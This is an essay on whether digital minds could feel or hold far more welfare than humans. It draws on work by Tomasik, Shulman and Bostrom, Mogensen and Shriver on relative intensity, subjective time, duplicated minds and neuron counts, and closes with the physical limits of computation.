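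Experiments on one person can't show whether the intensity of pain depends on the number of active pain neurons or on the share that are active, because doubling one doubles the other. We would need to compare brains of very different sizes, and nobody knows how to compare a mouse's agony with a human's. Rethink Priorities found little evidence that pain depends on the share of pain neurons firing, but the evidence that it depends on their total number across species is no better.

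Schukraft argues that constant extreme feelings would impair an animal's decisions. This is a reason to doubt that tiny brains are usually close to their maximum, but it doesn't count against the relative account itself, since an ant with 100 units could use three for a scratch and all of them for a fatal wound. Schukraft accepts that on a subject-relative account, insects don't characteristically have less intense experiences than other animals.

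Carl Shulman put a harder objection to Tomasik. If all of Harry's pleasures and pains became ten times weaker, he could still choose between foods and places to go, though he would stop noticing the faintest feelings. But he would remember his old feelings as stronger and richer. If intensity depended only on how Harry's feelings compare with one another, nothing except the faintest ones would have changed. Tomasik replies that Harry is comparing his feelings with his own starting point, and that Sam would also remember stronger feelings if his were reduced. This is a fair reply about comparing Harry with Sam, but it implies that Harry's feelings can all fade together. A relative account therefore has to measure them against something more stable than his current range, such as his brain's full capacity, if that hasn't shrunk too.

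The relative account has the most trouble with very simple systems. Tomasik reports Daniel Dewey's point that if a mind has only two possible states, pain and no pain, any pain takes up an enormous share of it, so the mind would seem to suffer terribly. Tomasik's own example is a branch predictor, a circuit that speeds up a computer by guessing which instructions it will need next. A wrong guess is, in a sense, the worst thing that can happen to the circuit, but it seems trivial compared with the worst outcome for a zebra, such as being conscious while predators tear it apart.

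A defender can reply that branch predictors feel nothing and that the relative account covers only beings that feel. But then the worst pain of the simplest conscious being would have to equal a human's. As a mind gained complexity, it would jump from no feeling to the full human range in one step, and Tomasik finds such boundaries absurd. The worst outcome also depends on how we describe the circuit's goal. If the goal is to avoid delay, Tomasik notes, the worst outcome is an infinite delay, and an ordinary wrong guess is only mildly bad.

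Tomasik hasn't chosen between the two accounts. He thinks the amount of emotion in a brain isn't a fact we could discover, because what we count depends partly on what we care about. If he is right, whether giant minds could suffer more intensely than humans also depends partly on what we care about. People who think a pain's strength is as real as its duration will reject this, and whether Harry's feelings faded does seem to have an answer that doesn't depend on our values.

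### Multiplying every number by a thousand

A digital mind could have enormous utilities without enormous feelings, because multiplying all its utilities by the same positive number changes none of its choices. Shulman and Bostrom point out that adding a constant to every utility also changes no choice in Von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard method, which derives utilities from choices between gambles. Suppose an agent can have tea for certain, worth 5, or toss a coin that gives it cake, worth 12, on heads and nothing, worth 0, on tails. The toss has an expected utility of 6, so the agent chooses it, and would still choose it if every utility were a million times larger or 100 higher.

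| | Tea | Average value of the coin toss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | 5 | 6 | Coin toss |
| Every utility plus 100 | 105 | 106 | Coin toss |
| Every utility times 1,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | Coin toss |

The cake is worth 12,000 in the last row, but the agent doesn't want it any more than before compared with the tea.

The same is true of many learning agents. After a reward $R$, the agent from the earlier discussion of prediction errors changes its estimate $V$ of an action's value to $V+\alpha(R-V)$. If engineers multiply every reward and every starting estimate by $c$, the new estimate is

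$$cV+\alpha(cR-cV)=c\,[V+\alpha(R-V)].$$

Every estimate is then $c$ times what it would have been, no matter how long the agent learns, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate behaves exactly as before.

Scaling up rewards does change the behaviour of some agents, because they choose partly at random. A common rule picks the better of two actions with probability $1/(1+e^{-g})$, where $g$ is the gap between the agent's estimates of their value. With a gap of 1, the agent picks the better action 73% of the time. If engineers multiply the rewards by ten, the gap becomes 10 and the agent picks the better action more than 99.99% of the time. But they could produce the same behaviour by leaving the rewards alone and making the rule ten times as sensitive to the gap. It would be strange if making choices less random were enough to make an agent's welfare much more intense.

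The rescaling argument shows that big numbers in a program are no evidence of strong feelings, but it doesn't show that intensity has a maximum. It would do so only if we added the premise that a feeling has no strength beyond its effect on choices. Intensity would then exist only relative to the agent's other preferences, and it would make no sense to say that one forager could feel everything a thousand times as strongly as another and still choose the same fruit. Harry's case is a reason to doubt this premise. If his feelings became ten times weaker, he would still make most of the same choices, but he would have lost something that mattered to him.

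If feelings depend on physical processes and not only on choices, rescaling could matter in some minds but not in others. In a brain, a stronger signal typically needs more impulses. A computer that stores every number in 32 bits uses 32 bits for both 1 and 1,000, so a larger reward might physically change only the pattern of bits.

### Freedom from pain as the limit of pleasure

In *Principal Doctrines*, Epicurus held that pleasure is greatest when all pain is gone. After that, it can vary but not increase. He also thought that unlimited time contains no more pleasure than limited time, if we judge the limits of pleasure by reason. That would cap the total amount of pleasure in a life as well as its intensity.

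According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Epicurus regarded freedom from pain and distress as itself a pleasure, which scholars call static pleasure, and distinguished it from "kinetic" pleasures such as agreeable smells. Konstan (2012), in *Epicurean Happiness*, takes kinetic pleasures to be unnecessary additions to the highest happiness. Arenson (2009), in *Pleasure and the Absence of Pain*, discusses a reading on which Epicurus counted any painless feeling, even an ordinary taste, as the highest pleasure.

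The Cyrenaics, who were rivals of Epicurus, and later Cicero objected that a state without pain is merely neutral. In the modern version of the objection, someone who is warm, fed and not thirsty eats a chocolate and greatly enjoys it. It seems obvious that she now feels better, though she wasn't in pain before.

Knutsson (2022) defends a version of Epicurus's view, on which no experience feels better than one completely free from disturbances. He lists more than a hundred disturbances, including boredom, regret, loneliness, tension and feelings of effort. Someone who is warm and fed may still be a little bored or feel the floor pressing against her feet, and eating chocolate may feel good to her only because it removes such disturbances. Knutsson says he always finds some disturbance when he attends to his own experience, but he mentions a person who sometimes finds none, for example while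 meditating.

People can fail to notice their own unpleasant feelings. Knutsson notes that someone may feel hungry without recognising the feeling as hunger, and that people may stop noticing a feeling that never goes away. Like Vinding, he cites Thisdell, who reports that 5-MeO-DMT felt no better than the closest he has come to an undisturbed state. Thisdell's testimony is useful because few people can compare the two, but he is one person remembering two very unusual states.

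Ecstatic seizures were hard to explain as relief from an unease that patients hadn't noticed. Two of Knutsson's correspondents raised the same problem for experiences that seem far better than a calm moment. Chronic tension might hide a large unease in some people, but it is hard to believe that this is true of everyone who has enjoyed a calm afternoon and then fallen in love.

Defenders also risk making the view true by definition. Knutsson sketches, without fully defending, the argument that if one experience feels better than another, the lesser one must lack something, so there is something dissatisfactory about it and it wasn't undisturbed. But if every possible improvement counts as proof of a disturbance, "undisturbed" just means "as good as possible". The claim that nothing feels better than an undisturbed experience is then trivially true, and we can't learn from it how good the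 best experience is or whether any human has come near it.

If the view is more than a definition, it has odd consequences. It implies that nothing could feel better than the life of a digital mind that experiences only a plain blue field and feels no boredom or want, so the simplest conscious program might already have reached the maximum. The view also sets no limit on how intense pain can be. Epicurus claimed only that extreme pain is brief and that continuous pain doesn't last long, and an arthritic hip that hurts for decades is a counterexample to the second claim.

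Vinding, of the Center for Reducing Suffering, points out that on such a view people tend to be much closer to the best possible feeling than to the worst, and that it makes little sense to call the two equally intense. Digital minds could still have less pain than humans, or more moments of the best possible feeling.

### Desires, knowledge and achievement

Theories of welfare that don't depend on feeling can have ceilings too. If welfare is the share of someone's desires that are satisfied, it can't exceed 100%. A mind whose only desire is that at least fourteen stars exist would then have a perfect life, and a human with 9,900 of 10,000 desires satisfied would have a slightly worse one. Few people would accept this. Counting satisfied desires instead removes the ceiling, because a mind can always have one more. But then engineers could raise a mind's welfare by giving it a desire that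 at least one star exists, another that at least two exist, and so on up to a billion.

Weighting desires by their strength avoids this trick but requires a common scale for different agents. Some proposals rely only on the structure of each agent's preferences and give every agent equal influence, for example by setting its worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. These proposals rule out superhumanly strong desires by stipulation. Shulman and Bostrom object that such methods might give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind. The methods also ignore the emotions by which we normally judge how badly someone wants something.

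Some goods on objective lists have a maximum and others don't. Blamelessness has one, because a mind that never did anything wrong couldn't improve its record. Knowledge seems to have no maximum, since there are infinitely many truths in mathematics alone. Shulman and Bostrom also discuss achievement, citing the philosophers Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas, who hold that the best achievements meet challenging goals through plans that divide into ever more intricate sub-plans. The tireless machine that Shulman and Bostrom imagine could keep adding layers of sub-plans.

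An unlimited supply of a good doesn't guarantee unlimited welfare. If the first theorem a mind proves adds 1 to its welfare and each later theorem adds half as much as the one before, its welfare from theorems never reaches 2. Welfare can grow without limit only if the value of later theorems, or deeper plans, doesn't fall too quickly. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could have far more of these goods than humans, but not that each further unit would be worth as much as the last.

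Some philosophers, following Aristotle, think that welfare is flourishing, or fulfilling one's own nature. Flourishing in this sense is close to relative intensity, because an ant can flourish completely as an ant. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could flourish at least as much as humans and probably somewhat more, but they find it less clear what radically superhuman flourishing would be.

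## Whether more computation would yield more experience

If nothing in the nature of feeling limits its intensity, an engineer might try to intensify a digital mind's feelings by giving it more computing power. She could run the same mind faster, copy it, duplicate its parts to protect against faults, or build a larger mind. Only the larger mind has a real chance of feeling anything more strongly. The other three methods would at most change the amount of experience, and philosophers disagree about how much they would change it.

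### Running the same mind faster

Computer chips run at billions of cycles per second, millions of times the rate at which neurons fire. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times as fast as humans. At 1,000 times human speed, a mind would live through about 2.7 years of its own time in a day. Doubling the speed would take roughly twice the hardware until the technology neared its limits, so a rich digital mind could buy more hardware to gain extra years of experience, which no human can do.

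Running a mind faster wouldn't make any moment feel stronger. A fast mind goes through the same steps in the same order as a slow one, so a mild headache would still be mild and would seem to last just as long. The faster mind would, however, fit more experience into a day. Shulman and Bostrom measure the amount of experience by subjective time, the time that passes from the mind's own point of view. Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, argues that nobody has found a good reason to do so.

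| Speed compared with a human brain | Time on the clock | Total pain, by the mind's own time | Total pain, by the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times as fast | 3.6 seconds | 5 | 0.005 |
| The same | 1 hour | 5 | 5 |
| A thousandth as fast | 42 days | 5 | 5,000 |

Mogensen asks what it could mean for a pain to feel longer. Believing that it lasted longer isn't enough, because six minutes of pain are no better for someone who thinks they were five. People in accidents often report that time slowed down. One student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said that the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. One theory is that people's thoughts speed up in these moments, so outside events seem slow by comparison. Mogensen finds it implausible that a pain gets worse merely because the sufferer is thinking faster. Racing thoughts might make the pain stronger by drawing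 attention to it, but that would change its intensity, not its duration.

Another theory holds that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that each frame feels equally long. One piece of evidence for frames is that people watching a spinning disc in steady light sometimes see it turn backwards, as wheels do in films. Some animals may have more frames per second than we do. Humans stop seeing a light flicker at about 60 flashes per second, while the pied flycatcher, a small bird, can still see the flicker at well over 100. But Mogensen thinks a mind whose experience flowed without frames is possible. If we measured pain by counting frames, such a mind's pain would contain no frames, infinitely many, or one however long it lasted, and none of these answers gives sensible comparisons.

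He considers one way to rescue the frames. Perhaps consciousness switches off between them, and a faster mind has shorter gaps. If each conscious moment lasts $x$ milliseconds and each gap lasts $y$, closing the gaps can multiply the pain by at most

$$1+\frac{y}{x}.$$

If conscious moments and the gaps between them are equally long, filling the gaps would double the time spent conscious. For a fast digital mind to suffer a million times as much per hour as a human in this way, humans would have to be conscious for only about a millionth of their waking lives. Even then, the digital mind would suffer more because it spent more clock time in pain.

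The best case for subjective time is a thought experiment. Tiny probes record everything that happens in Simone's nervous system from birth to death, and a computer then recreates her life, including all her experiences. One run takes less than an hour and another takes decades. Simone couldn't tell which run she was in, so many people conclude that both contain the same amount of pleasure and pain.

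Mogensen replies that to say the two lives feel alike, we need some way of matching the moments in one with the moments in the other. If we match them by the clock, the lives differ greatly, and if we match them by Simone's sense of time, we assume what the argument was supposed to prove. We also can't allow just any matching. He imagines a mind with almost no memory that feels a constant pain, in one case for one second and in another for two. We can pair every moment of the short pain with a moment of the long one that feels exactly the same, yet the long one is surely worse.

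This example doesn't refute subjective time, though. If the memoryless mind runs on a computer at a fixed speed, two seconds of pain take twice as many steps as one second, so someone who counts steps can agree that the longer pain is worse. Measuring welfare by clock time also implies that an engineer could make a happy life a thousand times as good by slowing the computer down, and this is hard to accept because the computer would do no extra calculations.

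Mogensen is open to the possibility that neither kind of duration matters in itself, and that longer pains are worse because of some deeper property, which fast and slow runs of the same computation might share. If they do, a faster computer would produce more experience per hour but no more per calculation.

### Copies of the same mind

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asked whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or share one. He called the view that there are two Duplication, and the view that there is only one Unification. He defended Duplication with several arguments:

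- **Ethics.** Suppose someone wants to copy a brain that is in severe pain. On Unification, the copy adds no pain, so we would have no reason based on suffering to object.
- **An infinite universe.** If the universe is infinite, chance produces every possible human brain state somewhere. On Unification, nobody could then cause any pain at all, because every possible pain would already exist.
- **Evidence.** Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, a few observers with faulty instruments measure 3.1. On Unification, each exact experience occurs only once, so correct readings are no more common than mistaken ones, and a reading of 2.7 tells us nothing.
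- **Intuition.** On Unification, whether pricking your finger creates a pain could depend on what is happening in a brain in a distant galaxy.

The argument from an infinite universe is weaker than it looks. If Duplication is true, such a universe already contains infinitely many instances of each pain, so adding one more doesn't increase the number. The argument from evidence avoids this problem because it relies on proportions, which can differ even when the totals are infinite.

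In a 2008 mailing-list discussion of the paper, Bruno called the reasoning about ethics "wishful thinking", since wanting our actions to make a difference doesn't show that they do. He thought ethics could survive anyway, because some experiences would be rarer than others relative to a person's situation. His objection to the ethical argument is fair, but it doesn't apply to the argument from evidence, which doesn't depend on what we want to be true.

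The philosopher Arnold Zuboff defended Unification by imagining two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap one small part at a time until each brain consists entirely of the other's matter. If you start at one end, there is no moment at which you move, yet you finish at the other, so Zuboff concluded that you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom answers that the puzzle is about personal identity, and that there is an experience at each end of the table throughout, whoever is having it.

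Neither view implies that copying makes a feeling stronger, because each copy feels exactly what the original felt. The views differ only about exact duplicates. Two copies of a digital worker would have different experiences as soon as they received different tasks, so there would then be two experiences on either view.

### Splitting a circuit, and adding spare parts

If two copies have two experiences, there must be some point at which one experience becomes two. Bostrom looks for it by dividing a computer lengthwise:

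1. A computer made of copper wires runs a conscious program, and current flows along each wire.
2. We imagine a plane running along the middle of each wire, which no current happens to cross.
3. Engineers slide a thin sheet of insulation into each wire where the imaginary plane was.
4. They cut through the insulation and move the two halves far apart.

Imagining a plane can't create a mind, and neither can moving apart two circuits that already work separately. So the second experience must begin when the insulation goes in. But no current was crossing the plane, so the insulation doesn't change any current's path. It changes only what would have happened if something had gone wrong. For example, if someone had blocked the upper half of a wire before the insulation went in, current would have flowed around the block through the lower half, but afterwards it couldn't.

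If Bostrom is right, engineers could double the amount of pain or pleasure just by dividing the copper they already have. It also seems to follow that thicker wires or more current would add nothing, because in his example the strength of the signal plays no part in the computation.

Duplicate components usually add no experience either. Suppose engineers double every logic gate (a basic component that combines signals) but join the outputs of each pair before they reach the next gate. Bostrom thinks there is still one experience, because the two copies of the circuit can't work independently and a single gate is far too simple to feel anything. If the engineers let the parallel stretches get longer before joining them, some stretches will eventually compute enough on their own to produce a fragment of a second experience.

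He also considers computers with unreliable parts. Suppose each gate gives the right output 99% of the time, and by luck a whole run matches that of a perfect machine. If the gates had been purely random, the matching run would only have looked like the program, and Bostrom thinks nobody would have felt anything. But it is implausible that experience vanishes suddenly at some exact level of unreliability, so he concludes that there can be a fraction of an experience, such as 0.85 of a mind.

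A pain whose quantity fell from 1 to 0.3 would feel just the same to the sufferer. There would be less of it only in the sense that there is less pain when one person has a headache instead of two. Bostrom considers calling this quantity "intensity" but warns that the word is misleading, since an intense pain normally feels different from a mild one. One could also say that the number of experiences is indeterminate in such cases. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open question whether pains of the same intensity can differ in how conscious they are.

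On Bostrom's view, redundant parts could increase the amount of experience by making a computer more reliable, but only up to one whole experience. For example, taking the majority output of three gates that are each right 99% of the time cuts errors from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000. Neurons are unreliable too, so a digital copy of someone's brain with more dependable parts might have slightly more of the same experience, though the experience wouldn't feel any stronger.

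### The best size for a mind

A larger mind might have feelings that no smaller mind can have. Shulman and Bostrom pose a dilemma about how large minds should be if we want the most welfare from a fixed amount of resources. If welfare grows more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger, we should build vast numbers of tiny minds, and insects may already have far more total capacity for welfare than humans. If welfare grows faster, we should build a few giant minds. The table shows the total welfare from 1,000 units of resources when each mind uses as many units as its size.

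| Size of each mind | Number of minds | Welfare grows with the square root of size | Welfare grows in proportion to size | Welfare grows with size to the power 1.5 | Square root of size above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 316 | 1,000 | 3,162 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 71 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | 31,623 | 31 |

Human-sized minds would be best only if welfare had a threshold or a kink near the human scale. Shulman and Bostrom think this would be a rather unlikely coincidence.

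A best size somewhere in the middle would be unsurprising. In the last column, every mind needs 50 units of machinery for things like memory and perception before it can feel anything, and welfare then grows with the square root of the rest, so the best size is 100 units, twice the overhead. It would be more surprising if the best size were close to that of the human brain. Suppose it could lie anywhere from a millionth of a human brain to ten billion human brains, with every tenfold range equally likely. The chance that it lies within a factor of about three of the human brain is then one in sixteen. Those limits are arbitrary, but wider ones would make the chance smaller.

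We might expect welfare to peak in minds of about human size because humans are the ones asking the question. Suppose the richest kinds of welfare require the same abilities that a creature needs to wonder about welfare. Any species that raises the question would then have those abilities, and one that acquired them recently may not be far past the threshold. This could explain why much smaller minds would do worse than ours, but not why larger ones would. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that our concept of well-being may itself come from human experience. If so, a human-sized optimum would be less of a coincidence, mainly because we had taken ourselves as the standard.

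Even if the human brain were the best size, it probably wouldn't have the best structure. Much of the cortex processes detailed vision, yet blind people seem just as aware as sighted people. A mind without that visual processing might therefore have as much welfare with fewer resources.

The dilemma is about total welfare, so it doesn't show whether a giant would feel more strongly or only contain more experience of the same strength.

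### Evidence from neuron counts

Animal brains vary greatly in size, so comparing them might show how welfare grows with scale. Some writers have suggested weighting an animal's interests by its number of neurons. Shriver, in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, a report for Rethink Priorities, assumes that moral weight depends on how good or bad experiences feel. On that assumption, he notes, the proposal works only if more neurons make feelings more intense.

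Shriver illustrates it with a choice between improving the welfare of ten humans or 5,000 chickens by two points each. Humans have about 86 billion neurons and chickens about 220 million, so a point for a human counts 390 times as much. Shriver favours the humans, by 20 points to 12.8, but he miscalculates the chickens' total. It is $5{,}000\times2/390=25.6$, which is more than the humans' 20. Weighting by neuron count would favour the humans here only if there were fewer than 3,900 chickens.

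Scientists can measure neuron counts, at least in principle, and the counts roughly match people's intuitions about which animals matter more. There is also a theoretical argument for using them to estimate how intensely an animal feels. If conscious states are identical to physical states of the brain, more of the relevant neurons could mean more intense feeling. But many conscious states are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, so only neurons in some regions would be relevant, and nobody knows exactly which. Functionalists identify feelings by what the feelings do, so they have less reason to expect extra neurons to intensify them. Extra neurons might instead let a creature suffer in more varied ways, or give it abilities that need a minimum amount of processing.

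Shriver objects mainly that neuron counts are a poor measure of processing power and that processing power may not determine feeling. A brain's processing power also depends on how fast its neurons fire and how they connect. Large bodies need many neurons just for sensing and moving, while bees do surprisingly sophisticated things with very few. Evidence from within a species doesn't help much, because some researchers have found that people who are more sensitive to pain have thicker cortex in a particular region and others have found the opposite. Shriver also argues that a brain could gain neurons without any change in behaviour or in the processes that produce emotion.

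We can't tell from behaviour whether more computation yields more experience. If surgeons duplicated a woman's brain and connected both brains to her body, her muscles would receive twice the signal and she would overreact to everything. The surgeons could restore her normal behaviour by making the feelings in each brain half as strong or by making her muscles half as responsive. She would act the same either way, but there would be twice as much feeling in the second case. Evolution could also have made either kind of adjustment in animals with larger brains.

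Another imaginary operation suggests that idle neurons don't matter. Suppose surgeons removed every neuron that wasn't going to fire during a headache. The remaining neurons would behave exactly as they would have anyway, so the headache should feel the same. If so, total neuron counts include many cells that contribute nothing to a given pain. The case also counts against the view that pain depends on the share of neurons firing, because the operation raises that share. But the argument assumes that only actual events matter. Bostrom's split wire suggests otherwise, because the number of experiences changes even though the current flows in the same places.

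Extra neurons might add minds instead of strengthening feelings, if some groups of neurons inside one brain have experiences of their own. A larger brain could then contain more suffering even though the person felt no worse. Rethink Priorities examined this idea and recommended against acting on it for now. On standard versions of functionalism, a state is conscious only if it has the right connections to the senses, to other mental states and to behaviour, and few groups of neurons inside a brain are likely to have all of these.

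Rethink Priorities concluded that neuron counts should be only one part of a combined score. In the discussion of *Is RP's Moral Weights Project Too Animal Friendly*, a member of the project said its main result was that many farmed animals can probably feel pains not much less intense than human ones. If that is right, a several-hundredfold difference in neurons makes little difference to the intensity of the worst possible pain. But this estimate is based on indirect evidence, and it can't show what would happen in a mind far larger than ours.

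### What theories of consciousness imply

According to Shriver, most leading theories of consciousness don't specify how experience depends on the number of neurons. Some do have implications for larger minds, but these mostly concern whether a system is conscious, or how conscious it is, rather than how good or bad it feels.

In global workspace theory, many specialised processes work unconsciously and in parallel, competing to place information in a shared workspace. Information becomes conscious when the workspace broadcasts it to the rest of the system. The workspace is small, which would explain why people can keep only a few things in mind at once. A mind with a million times as many specialised processes but the same workspace would know far more than a human, but would still be conscious of only a few things at a time.

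Engineers could give a digital mind a larger workspace. It might then experience a pain, a symphony and a mathematical proof at once, where a human would have to switch between them. The digital mind would have more experience, but its pain needn't be stronger. The worst possible pain would get worse only if intensity is absolute and not relative to a mind's capacity, and workspace theory is compatible with either view.

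The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory measures how conscious a system is by a quantity called $\Phi$ (phi), which is roughly how much the system as a whole affects its own states beyond what its parts do separately. $\Phi$ has no maximum, so under this theory a large enough system could be far more conscious than any human. But an experience with high $\Phi$ could be neither good nor bad, so high $\Phi$ doesn't imply great pleasure or pain.

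The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that a large network of simple logic gates, wired in a regular pattern, could have a higher $\Phi$ than a human brain while doing nothing remotely intelligent. He took this as a refutation of integrated information theory. Tononi accepted the consequence and held that even a simple grid could be conscious. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to reject the theory, which is the only well-known one on which consciousness clearly has no upper limit.

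In integrated information theory, the amount of experience a machine has is measured by $\Phi$, which depends on how the machine's physical parts affect one another, not on the program it runs. Supporters of the theory argue that ordinary computers have very little $\Phi$, so a vast simulation of a happy brain might contain almost no experience. If so, more computation would produce more experience only on specially built hardware.

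Other theories might be satisfied by very small systems. Shulman and Bostrom cite an argument by Michael Herzog and two colleagues that many theories precise enough to apply to computers have this problem. For example, a programmer could write a few short routines that compete to change one shared variable, which all of them then read. On a literal reading of global workspace theory, this program has a global workspace. If it were conscious and could feel good or bad, the way to get the most welfare from a given amount of computation might be to run billions of copies of it. Defenders of these theories could require a minimum level of complexity, but they would need an independent reason for the level they chose.

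### What experts expected in 2025

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about conscious computer systems. The respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Caviola and Saad recruited them through research groups and professional contacts, and warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important.

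For one question, respondents assumed that someone creates the first digital mind by 2040, using machine learning. They then estimated what share of all digital minds' welfare, ten years later, would belong to minds with more than 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human. The median answer was 7.5% and the most common was 0%. The mean was 23.1%, because a minority gave much higher figures.

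Some respondents doubted that anyone could build such minds so soon, or that companies would want to when many smaller systems would be cheaper and more useful. Others thought that welfare might grow more slowly than computing power, with extra processing producing finer distinctions between feelings instead of stronger feelings. A few questioned whether it means anything to say that a mind has 1,000 times a human's welfare capacity. Respondents on the other side argued that digital minds have no obvious upper limit and could run much faster than brains. Some added that humans may already be super-beneficiaries compared with insects.

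One respondent argued that if even a few minds had such enormous capacities, they would account for nearly all the welfare, and otherwise for almost none. This helps to interpret the low median, since an answer of 7.5% might mean a 7.5% chance that these minds dominate, rather than a firm belief that they will be a small minority.

Respondents were much less sceptical about total welfare capacity. Their median estimates implied that digital minds could together have the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first digital mind. Most respondents therefore seem to have expected large numbers of minds instead of a few with enormous capacity. The answers are weaker evidence about how intensely any mind could feel, because Caviola and Saad's description of super-beneficiaries included minds that run faster or use more hardware. Someone could therefore expect minds with 1,000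 times human welfare capacity without expecting them to feel anything more intensely than people do.

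## What physics allows per kilogram and per joule

A digital mind with a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare would need matter and energy to run. Physicists have calculated the most computation that a kilogram of matter or a joule of energy could provide. These limits apply to every possible computer and are far beyond what brains or today's chips achieve.

### Limits on erasing, speed and memory

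Erasing information costs energy. When a computer resets a bit to 0, the old value, which might have been 0 or 1, has to go somewhere. If the computer doesn't store it in another bit, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, as heat. Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit at absolute temperature $T$ gives off at least

$$kT\ln 2$$

joules, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $1.38\times10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, about room temperature, this Landauer limit is $2.9\times10^{-21}$ joules. A joule therefore pays for at most $3.5\times10^{20}$ erasures.

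A separate limit, the Margolus–Levitin bound, applies to speed. To compute, a system has to move from one state to another that is clearly distinguishable from it. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy $E$ needs at least $\pi\hbar/2E$ seconds to do this, where $\hbar$ is Planck's reduced constant, $1.05\times10^{-34}$ joule-seconds. It can therefore perform at most

$$\frac{2E}{\pi\hbar}$$

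operations per second. The physicist Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied this to a one-kilogram computer. By $E=mc^2$, a kilogram contains $9\times10^{16}$ joules, which would allow about $5.4\times10^{50}$ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more components doesn't help. If a thousand logic gates share it, each gate runs a thousandth as fast, and the total stays the same.

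The Landauer limit applies to energy a computer loses as heat, while the Margolus–Levitin bound applies to energy it retains and can keep using.

Memory has a limit too. A sphere of radius $R$ containing energy $E$ can hold at most

$$\frac{2\pi ER}{\hbar c\ln 2}$$

bits, where $c$ is the speed of light. This is the Bekenstein bound, and Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, calculates that it would allow 44 bits in a single proton. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, it allows about $1.6\times10^{42}$ bits. Sandberg notes that a tighter limit usually applies in practice. A kilogram of pure light in a one-litre container could store only about $2\times10^{31}$ bits.

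| Limit | What it restricts | Example | Does it apply if nothing is erased? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer | Heat per bit erased | $2.9\times10^{-21}$ joules at 300 K | No |
| Margolus–Levitin | Operations per second | $5.4\times10^{50}$ for a kilogram | Yes |
| Bekenstein | Bits stored | $1.6\times10^{42}$ for a kilogram in one litre | Yes |

Nobody expects to build Lloyd's computer. It would have to use all the energy in its matter, and Lloyd says its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion. In an ordinary laptop, nearly all the energy is in the mass of the particles, so almost none is available for logic. Sandberg estimates that the practical limit for each part of a computer made of molecules is about $10^{15}$ switches per second, because faster switching would take more energy than the chemical bonds can withstand.

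### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to steps that lose information. The logical operation AND loses information because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so you can always work out its input from its output. It therefore needn't give off any heat, though John von Neumann speculated in the 1950s that every operation must give off $kT\ln 2$. In 1973, Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any calculation using only reversible steps, whose inputs can be recovered from their outputs.

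A computer that adds 3 and 5 and keeps only the 8 has lost information, because 2 and 6 also add up to 8. If it also keeps the 3, it can recover the 5. Such records would soon fill its memory, but it can copy the final answer and then run the whole calculation backwards, which returns the records to their starting state without erasing anything. The extra time and memory needed are fairly modest.

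A reversible computer avoids most of the energy dissipation in Landauer's limit, but the other physical limits still apply. Each step moves the computer into a distinguishable state, so the Margolus–Levitin bound applies. The records it keeps take up memory, so the Bekenstein bound matters slightly more than it does for an irreversible computer. Its signals still can't travel faster than light.

Sandberg gives two reasons why even a reversible computer would have to erase something. Correcting an error turns many possible faulty states into one correct state, which loses information. A computer that takes in data from the outside world also can't always undo that step, because the world keeps changing.

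Errors could be very rare, though. If a bit sits behind an energy barrier of $10^{-19}$ joules, about the strength of a molecular bond, the chance that heat knocks it over the barrier at 300 K is proportional to $e^{-24}$, which is about 3 in 100 billion. Cooling the computer makes errors rarer still.

### What a brain could do with 20 watts

A brain runs on about 20 watts at about 310 K. At that temperature, 20 watts would pay for about $7\times10^{21}$ erasures per second.

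We can estimate how much of this computation a mind like ours would need from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith counts floating-point operations, which are additions or multiplications of two numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation. His main method starts from the roughly $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ signals that arrive each second at synapses, the connections between neurons. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second. He thinks it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ per second would be enough to match the brain's performance, and puts the chance of needing more than $10^{21}$ per second below 10%. He consulted more than 30 experts and warns that they don't agree.

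To compare these figures with the energy budget, we have to assume how many bits each operation erases. An operation that takes two 8-bit numbers and keeps only one 8-bit result erases at least 8 bits. Digital circuits also discard intermediate results, so an efficient circuit for multiplying two $n$-bit numbers erases about $8n^2$ bits, or 512 for 8-bit numbers.

| Bits erased per operation | Operations per second on 20 watts | Compared with $10^{15}$ |
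|---|---|---|
| 8 | $9\times10^{20}$ | 900,000 times |
| 512 | $1.4\times10^{19}$ | 14,000 times |

If $10^{15}$ operations per second are enough to match the brain and each operation erases 8 bits, an ideal computer could do it on about 20 microwatts. The V100, a graphics chip that Carlsmith used for comparison, performs about $10^{14}$ operations per second on 300 watts, so reaching $10^{15}$ would take ten of them, using 3,000 watts. Newer chips are more efficient but still very far from the limit.

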